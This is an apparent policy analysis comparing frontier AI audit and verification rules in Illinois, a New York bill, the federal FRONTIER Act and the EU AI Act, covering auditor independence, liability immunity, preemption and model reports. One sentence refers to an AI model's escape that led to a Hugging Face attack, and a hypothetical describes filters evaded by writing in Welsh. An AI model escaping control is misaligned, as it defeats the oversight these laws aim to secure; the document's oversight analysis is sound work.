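Two weeks before the Illinois House passed SB 315, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026), which would require each large frontier developer to hire a *third party verifier* every year. The bill is meant to restore the outside review that New York's legislators had cut from the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that the original requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness.

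FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows no votes on the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on May 15. An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology on July 29. The legislative session ends with the year, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills in January unless the legislature acts before then.

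The verifier's report would cover four subjects:

- whether the developer followed its framework, and any instances of noncompliance;
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail for anyone to assess compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk, or about its own compliance, conflict with the verifier's findings.

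The New York verifier would have to list the late biological test, since the bill has no exception for immaterial lapses. The verifier would also review the framework's clarity, and so could report that a promise to run tests "as appropriate" was too vague to check. An Illinois auditor may have to report compliance with the same promise.

The last item on the list would be most useful to a regulator who relies on what companies say. If a chief executive told a legislative committee that her company tests every model before release, a New York verifier who had seen the log for the fourth model would have to report the conflict. An Illinois auditor should in principle catch the same falsehood, because section 10 includes the ban on false statements, but none of the seven required parts mentions speeches or testimony. If New York's AI office ever required an officer's signed certification, the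 verifier's duty would extend to that document too.

New York would also distribute the findings differently.

| Reader | Illinois law | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor or verifier | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer may impose | All materials reasonably necessary, with the level of access set by state rules |
| State officials | The report with the developer's redactions | The unredacted report, on request |
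| Public | A summary and a redacted report, both published by the developer | A summary only, published by the verifier |

The public would learn less in New York, where the bill exempts the full report from public records requests. But the company could not write the summary in its own favor, and officials could compare the summary with the report. New York's arrangement is clearly better for checking the auditor.

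Under the New York bill, developers could choose any verifier until 2029, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, they could use only verifiers accredited by the state's AI office. The office would have to write the accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, covering expertise and conflicts of interest, and review them every year. It could revoke a verifier's accreditation, which would give verifiers a reason to be careful, one that Illinois auditors lack. It could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with a frontier developer for some time after they leave.

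The New York bill does not require anyone to sign the report or assess the company's internal controls, although the office could add both requirements when it sets the report's minimum contents.

According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), a companion bill would have the office set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill is also still in committee.

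### The case against mandatory audits

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, ten days after Edly-Allen filed the first audit clause, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Most of the organized opposition came from technology trade groups, and most of it concerned the audit.

At the first committee hearing, on May 13, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, Schweikert reported. He was right about that version of the bill, which required only that the audit be independent and follow "best practices". The next version added requirements for competence and financial independence, and Curran later joined the bill's sponsors.

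Trade groups objected to the audit requirement. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or strike the audit clause. It argued that the bill's "generally accepted auditing standards" do not exist for frontier model safety, and that the bill assigned no one to create them. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress called the result "all liability and no standards" in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

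After Pritzker signed the bill, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replied that the audit is relatively modest because it tests whether a company kept its own commitments, not whether its safeguards are good enough. It also argued that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law itself would help auditing expertise grow.

The reply is convincing about specific promises, because accountants already have rules for planning an audit, choosing samples and deciding how much evidence is enough. But the NYU center itself warned that nobody can meaningfully audit a vague commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Linero's complaint is therefore partly about the frameworks, and companies could address it by writing clearer ones.

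NetChoice was right that Illinois has left audit standards to develop on their own. The act requires no state agency to write them or to license auditors, and the NYU center could only suggest that the emergency agency issue nonbinding guidance. New York's bill would have the state's AI office write the standards and license auditors.

Some opponents of SB 315 wanted a study before audits were required. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from a trade association of computer and communications companies, cited Virginia's approach. Virginia has told its technology department to examine whether licensed independent verification organizations are feasible and whether objective measures of AI risk exist. Supporters of the bill saw reasons not to delay audits for a study. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified that three leading companies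 had reported in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) told Edly-Allen that there were not yet enough qualified auditors, so companies might break the law because they could not hire one. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had asked legislative staff and a working group of lawmakers to look into this. He said in Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that there was already a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms able to do the work.

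Didech did not name any audit firms, but a few competent ones could serve every company that needs an audit, because the act requires audits only of companies above both its computing and revenue thresholds. The revenue threshold is $500 million, and companies above it can afford lawyers. This answers most of an objection from Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups and told Schweikert that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Kudon replied that $500 million will come to seem small as the industry grows.

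Auditors depend on the developers they audit, more so when there are so few clients. The developer chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Illinois forbids a developer to pay more for a favorable report, but the developer can still replace an auditor who writes a harsh one. A specialist firm with four clients could lose a quarter of its income if one left. The developer has a strong reason to prefer a lenient firm, because a candid report on the late biological test would give the Attorney General the evidence for a $1 million claim.

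After Enron, Congress limited the consulting that auditors could do for their audit clients and set up a regulator for auditors. The Illinois act does neither. The accreditation in New York's bill would work somewhat like a regulator, although the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Illinois already makes large frontier developers share the cost of administering the act, and it could have used the same fees to hire auditors itself.

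### If federal law intervenes

Section 17 of the Illinois act lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead, once the state's emergency agency has designated it as equivalent. The May 11 version would have allowed this for a federal rule with no audits. The final version allows it only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. President Trump's September 2026 accord with six AI companies asks them to use external auditors. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding, so it probably could not qualify.

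Congress could also override the state. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, made public in June, that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. A requirement to audit a company's pre-release tests might well fit that description. Pritzker has asked Congress to build on state laws rather than override them. At the end of November, FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed SB 315 among the laws due to take effect on January 1. If Congress enacted the draft during 2027, Illinois could lose the power to enforce its audit requirement before any auditor had signed a report.

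## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers under a federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 federal proposal that could have blocked the Illinois audit. They split it into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill would require the biggest developers to hire a federally licensed *independent verification organization* (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, a judgment Illinois auditors do not have to make.

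The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version but not its text, so the July bill is still the only full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

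### Three sizes of developer

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum, but it has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
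| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | A published framework, a yearly compliance audit, regular summaries of risk from internal use, and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws don't. A startup that has raised billions but earned only $60 million in three years would count as large under the federal bill, but not under the state laws until it earned $500 million in one year. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

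The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. A developer would therefore probably have to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's rules.

### The yearly compliance audit

The audit for large developers closely follows the Illinois one, including the "substantially complied" standard and the lead auditor's signature. The auditor does not need a license.

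The federal audit covers only the framework, whereas the Illinois audit also covers transparency reports, redactions and the ban on false statements. A federal auditor would therefore have no duty to check what the company had told the public.

The Under Secretary would, however, set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. This could stop a large developer from passing its audit with a framework that commits it to almost nothing. The bill is less clear about who could read the whole audit report. Its audit clause gives officials only a redacted copy, but its general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

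### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The most natural reading is that a model passes when B > p × H, where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and H is the harm that catastrophe would cause.

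Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the only catastrophe it foresees is an engineered epidemic costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that epidemic is below 0.2 percent. To estimate the probability, the IVO might reason as follows:

- about 100 people will seriously try to get the model's help with a biological weapon;
- the filters fail in 1 percent of attempts, so one person gets that help;
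- the chance that this person then causes an epidemic is somewhere between 0.05 percent and 1 percent.

The model passes at the low end of that range and fails at the high end. Testing can measure the filters' failure rate, but the other two figures are largely guesses about people. Two careful IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about adequacy from the same test log, whereas two compliance auditors would rarely disagree about whether a test took place.

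The benefits are uncertain too. The bill does not define them or say whether the developer's own profits count. If the developer persuaded the IVO to expect $60 billion in benefits instead of $20 billion, the acceptable probability of an epidemic would triple without any change to the safeguards. Most of the benefits would go to the developer and its customers, while the epidemic would also kill people who had never used the model.

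The test is also weak because it compares total benefit with total risk. Suppose the probability is 0.1 percent, so the model passes, and a $1 million filter would halve that probability. The filter would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the definition would not require it. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care probably would have, because a careful company would spend $1 million to prevent that much harm.

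Despite these problems, somebody has to judge adequacy if the law is to do more than hold companies to their own promises. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the bill because it lets licensed assessors set the technical standards and revise them as models change. A regulator could also ask the IVO to show its estimates, as in the list above, which would at least reveal where two assessors disagree.

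### Getting and losing a license

To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses meet the benefit-and-risk test.

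Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take on the work. If no applicant qualified, they would never have to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Under Secretary issued the first such license that December, developers would have to hire an IVO starting in December 2028, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

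The developer would choose its IVO, as an Illinois developer chooses its auditor. Unlike the Illinois law, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to fail the test. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

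Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, expects competing IVOs to improve their methods faster than a statute could. But developers might choose lenient IVOs over those with good methods, and the failures that would expose a lenient IVO should be rare. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the market is competitive and independent.

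### What the lead official certifies

Each assessment report would carry the signature of the IVO's lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, certifying that:

1. the report is accurate and does not omit any material information;
2. the IVO was qualified to conduct the assessment;
3. the IVO is free from conflicts of interest, as federal rules define them;
4. the assessment complied with the federal rules for IVOs.

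None of the four certifications is a direct promise that the model is acceptably safe. The first covers that judgment indirectly, because the report must assess adequacy in detail, but "accurate" is an awkward word for an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The lead official would have better grounds for certifying that the report includes every relevant test result the IVO saw.

After the developer responds to the report, the bill requires the lead official to sign a second document that directly states an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill calls this opinion a "professional judgment", so a mistaken opinion is not automatically a false statement.

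### One assessment, with dates

Suppose that Tarn Hollow AI, the company in the invented SB 1047 statement, has become a very large developer, and that Pell Street Labs has obtained a license and now assesses Tarn Hollow.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2029 | Pell Street sends its report to Tarn Hollow and the Under Secretary at the same time. It has found that users can defeat the biological filters by writing in Welsh, and it recommends retraining them. |
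| March 15 (day 14) | Tarn Hollow tells Pell Street in writing that it will retrain the filters and apply them to every version of the model. |
| March 22 (day 21) | Pell Street's lead official signs an opinion that this plan is adequate. |
| March 31 (day 30) | Tarn Hollow sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of Pell Street's report. |
| September 1 | Pell Street sends its next assessment report. |

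Pell Street sends its report to Tarn Hollow and the government at the same time, so Tarn Hollow cannot delay it or negotiate over the wording before the government sees it. Pell Street could also report more often than every six months if it thought the risks justified it.

The post-assessment report must contain the framework, a summary of the IVO's findings and its signed opinion. It must also include the IVO's name, address, email and telephone number, and identify the lead official. SB 1047 would have required contact details for any third party the officer relied on. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official reading the developer's summary would already have the IVO's original report and could compare the two.

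The March 22 opinion may cover actions that Tarn Hollow only "intends to take". If the company never retrained the filters, Pell Street's opinion could have been sound even though the public was no safer. Pell Street is supposed to monitor the company continuously, but its next regular report might not come until September.

The bill does not directly require Tarn Hollow to accept the recommendation either. The company has to describe its response, which could be to do nothing. Pell Street would then sign an opinion that the response was inadequate. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so whether Tarn Hollow had to act would depend largely on those rules.

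### When a true statement becomes false

Tarn Hollow wrote in its March 31 report that the new filters covered every version of the model. Suppose this was true until May 3, when an update switched the filters off for business customers. If Pell Street discovers this on May 10 and concludes that the statement is no longer accurate, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and Tarn Hollow within seven days, by May 17.

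Tarn Hollow then has seven days to describe its response, and Pell Street has another seven to give a signed opinion. If each takes the full time, they finish on May 24 and May 31. Tarn Hollow must send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by June 7.

The same duty applies if new information invalidates an earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, or means the recommended fixes would no longer be enough. This duty addresses a weakness in SB 1047's yearly statement, which could have become false the day after the officer signed it. But the seven days start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when the company's engineers learn of the problem. An engineer who noticed the missing filters on May 4 would have no duty under this clause to tell Pell Street, and Pell Street is entitled to the company's records only "upon request".

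The public might never learn of the correction. Developers must publish the regular assessment reports in redacted form, but the bill does not require them to publish supplemental ones.

### What officials could demand

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce the IVO's findings, check that the developer had carried out corrective actions, or monitor a significant change in risk. The order could go to the developer or to "a licensed IVO". That wording seems to let the government use a second IVO to check the first, which would help if it suspected Pell Street of being lenient with a client.

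The IVO and the developer would have to keep the unredacted assessment report and supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General on request. If officials thought a redaction in the public copy removed too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it.

A developer that broke the main verification duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The same penalty applies to a material misrepresentation or omission in a post-assessment report, and the government would not have to show that the developer lied or that anyone was harmed. If Tarn Hollow's filters had never covered business customers, its statement would have been false from March 31. A court that treated the falsehood as continuing until May 17 could impose up to $47 million.

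The penalty provision's list of duties omits the duties to keep records and to show officials unredacted material. It does include the subsection on state attorneys general receiving reports, but that subsection imposes no duty on developers, so the drafters may have cited the wrong one. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the company to hand over the documents.

If an IVO concluded that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days by provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies fix gaps earlier, since a model could fail the adequacy test for months without posing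 an imminent risk.

### Whether verifiers should be immune from lawsuits

The bill bars an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion. The bill's penalty is loss of the license, with no fine. Existing federal law also makes it a crime to lie willfully to a federal agency.

If a licensed IVO assessed a model that later contributed to a catastrophe, nobody could sue the IVO for the resulting losses, except for death or serious physical injury caused by *willful misconduct*. The bill borrows this term from the federal law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. The term means acting intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly probable. Plaintiffs would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could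 not demand the IVO's internal documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

There is a good argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability. A specialist firm with forty employees could not pay even a small part of the damages from an epidemic, and an insurer might refuse to cover the firm. Without protection, the most competent firms might decline the work or write reports so full of qualifications that officials could not use them. The developer, which built the model and decided to release it, would still be liable because the immunity does not extend to developers.

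However, the threat of lawsuits is one of an auditor's main reasons to resist pressure from the client who pays it. Skipping half the tests out of laziness would probably not meet the definition of willful misconduct by an IVO. The owners of a power grid also could not sue over a cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage but injured nobody, even if the IVO had lied in its report. Losing its license would matter less to an IVO that was about to leave the business.

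The argument about ruinous damages supports a limit on liability, but not immunity this broad. Congress could cap an IVO's damages at, say, ten times its fee and let victims sue over reckless work as well as willful misconduct. A cap would let insurers calculate the most they could lose, and the IVO would still risk losing money if its work was reckless. The June draft already contained a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so the immunity was not a late concession.

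### No signature from the company, and less room for the states

The July bill requires signatures only from the lead auditor and the IVO's lead official. It does not require a developer's officer to certify anything. The company submits the post-assessment report, but the bill does not say who must sign it or how that person should check it. The registration form, like New York's, contains no claim about safety.

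The Under Secretary may require additional information in the post-assessment report. That power might cover a rule requiring an officer to describe how she checked the report, although a company could argue that a personal certification is more than "information".

States would have trouble filling the gap because Section 9 would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risk practices, third-party audits or incident reporting. An officer's statement like the one in SB 1047 is a disclosure about those practices, so New York's AI office could probably no longer require one. A state might be able to argue that its existing law survives because the bar covers only "new" obligations, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

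The bill would probably also preempt California's ban on false statements and replace it with a weaker one. The federal ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows to be inaccurate, so a chief executive could mislead a conference audience without violating it. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI.

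The bill could also leave companies with no enforceable duty to follow a framework for a year. The July text sets no starting date for its limits on state law, so they would apply on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia objected at a December panel to a three-year bar on state laws. The June draft had that three-year limit. The July bill's limits on state law have no end date, so his objection applies to them more strongly.

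Trahan's November revision would reverse much of this by letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state requirement for an officer's signature should then survive, since the July bill has no equivalent. The Illinois audit is a harder case because it covers more documents than the federal audit but doesn't require the auditor to judge adequacy. The outcome might depend on whether a court compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

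The July bill also lacks protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that the June draft had protected employees across the industry. The July bill still lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it does not stop a company from firing an employee who does. The omission matters for verification because an engineer who knows that the filters are off may be the IVO's best source.

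### Where the companies and the White House stand

OpenAI supports the outside assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, explained this position to lawmakers at a Washington roundtable in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

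Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. These measures overlap with the IVO's role. He would also let the government block risky training, and would require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The July bill has no such waiting period, and its emergency powers apply only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

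The main risk of capture under the FRONTIER Act seems to be that the few companies paying the IVOs will gain influence over them. "Regulatory capture" usually means that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it too expensive for newcomers. The Act's most expensive duty is unlikely to have that effect, because a newcomer would not need an IVO until it had spent $10 billion on AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe Amodei's plan, Axios reported in December, but he was not talking about the Act.

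The White House has put more effort into limiting state laws than into requiring verification. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its September accord with AI companies made external audits voluntary. The July bill would give the administration the single standard it wants but would also require assessments. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

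## The European Union: model reports and the AI Office's powers

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable AI models, while Congress is still debating the FRONTIER Act. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. For the past four months, the European Commission's AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, test models and fine companies. Most developers of the riskiest models have agreed to send the Office a long report explaining why each model is safe enough to release, but no officer has to sign it.

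### Systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Article 3 of the Act defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

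The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage. The fifty unconnected frauds that fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe. The Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold, but a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

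Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### The framework and the model report

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission (2025) published the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025. Signing is optional, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that complies with the Act in another way has to show the Commission that its method is adequate.

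A signatory first writes a *Safety and Security Framework*, much like the frameworks that California and New York require. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and the safeguards that each tier calls for. It must explain why a model that stays within these limits poses an acceptable risk. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, so one document may be able to serve in both Europe and the United States.

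The signatory must also leave a *safety margin* when it applies its limits. Suppose a company sets a tier at 60 percent on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and its model scores 55. If a more skillful tester might have raised that score by ten points, the company should treat the tier as reached.

By the time it releases the model, the company must send the AI Office a *model report*. Its account of the evaluations must include:

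- all results that help to explain the model's systemic risks;
- how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, and how they tried to bring out the model's full abilities;
- how the scores compare across versions of the model and, where possible, with human scores;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had.

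The report must then justify in detail the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead. Like the SB 1047 statement, the EU report therefore addresses adequacy as well as compliance, although the company still judges itself against limits it sets.

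The random samples let an official see what the testers counted as a dangerous answer, but five are too few to check a score. Suppose Tarn Hollow AI, the invented company from earlier sections, reports that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous questions when the true figure is 90 percent. The chance that five random samples contain no failure is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. An official would need 29 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, but the company draws them, so the Office has to trust that they are random.

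If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its justification, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. These rules would catch the company that trained its model for three more weeks after the biological test only if someone there recognized that the extra training mattered.

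The AI Office does not approve the report, and the company may release the model on the day it sends the report. With the Office's agreement, a company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends its justification for the release on time.

### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, lists two exceptions: the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

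The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the Code's process. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. This makes sense for a slightly cheaper version of an existing model. It is riskier when the benchmarks miss the ability that changed, because the company skips the outside test that might have found the change.

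To use the second exception, a company must have started its search for an evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that finds no evaluator may still release the model, but should leave a wider safety margin.

Outside evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company chooses these evaluators, and they do not need a license, unlike the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act. In the model report, the company must explain why it chose them and include any available reports they wrote. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the company must explain in the report which exception applied.

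### Responsibility without a signature

Signatories to the Code commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk among senior people. The board or one of its committees oversees how the company manages the risk, and executives manage it day to day. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and this person must not also run research or product development. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, must assure the board that the company's risk management works.

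This arrangement gives one executive the job of finding out whether the tests took place. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored have no such role. But neither the Code nor the Act requires that executive, or any other named officer, to sign the model report or certify that it is accurate. A company signs the Code once, when it joins, to promise how it will act in the future.

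The Commission's formal requests for information come closest to making an individual responsible. The people legally authorized to represent the company must supply the information, or a lawyer may do so for them. They do not have to describe what they checked, and the company pays any fine.

### The signed declaration for high-risk systems

The same Act requires a signature for less powerful technology. A *high-risk AI system* is one used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or as a safety component in a regulated product such as a lift. Article 47 requires the system's provider to sign an *EU declaration of conformity* stating that the system meets the Act's requirements. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance.

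Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system and the company, cite any technical standards the company relied on, and give the date and place of signature. It must also give the signer's name and job title, and name the company for which they signed. If a *notified body* (an outside organization that a government has designated to assess products) took part, the declaration must give the body's name and identification number, describe the assessment, and identify the certificate the body issued.

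| | Model report under the EU Code | EU declaration of conformity | SB 1047 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The system meets the Act's requirements | The developer met its safety duties |
| Signer | None required | A named person, of any seniority | Chief technology officer or above |
| Signer's own checks | No account required | No account required | Described in the statement |
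| Outsiders | Choice of evaluators explained, available reports included | Notified body and certificate, if any | Contact details of anyone relied upon |
| Recipient | AI Office, by release | National authorities, on request | Attorney General, within 30 days of release |

The declaration is easy to trace to a person but may contain little evidence. For most of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, including recruitment, the company can assess its own system without a notified body. The model report contains far more about testing, but no one's name is attached to it.

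The two documents could also cover the same technology. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, someone at the firm must sign for the tool, even though OpenAI ran most of the tests on the model.

European product law has used signed declarations for decades because manufacturers of products such as toys and lifts have detailed standards to sign against. The standards for AI are late, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this is one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for purposes listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Most companies will therefore not have to sign a declaration for a high-risk AI system for at least another year.

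### Requests, tests and orders

One of the Commission's three main powers over general-purpose models is to demand information under Article 91. It can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading reply. This power covers test logs. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such power.

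If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also test models to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to appoint outside experts to run the tests and to demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for the evaluations and for selecting the experts.

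Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if one of these evaluations has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Because an order to reduce risk depends on an evaluation, the Commission may need to test a model, or have experts test it, before it can require better safeguards.

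The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to refusing access, ignoring an order, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission does not have to show that anyone lied or was harmed. The officer who ignored an engineer's email about the untested model would have exposed her company to a fine, but the officer misled by a software fault probably would not have.

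The clause on false information most naturally covers replies to formal requests, but a company sends its model report without such a request. If a model report contained a false claim, the Commission could argue that the company had neglected its duties under Article 55. It would be simpler to ask the company formally whether the claim was true. An honest answer would reveal the problem, and a false one would clearly expose the company to a fine.

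The AI Office has stronger powers over a finished AI system than over its underlying model when both come from the same company. According to Mondaq, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people about such a system. Its powers over models do not include inspections, so an official investigating a missing test would mostly have to ask for the records.

### The first four months of enforcement

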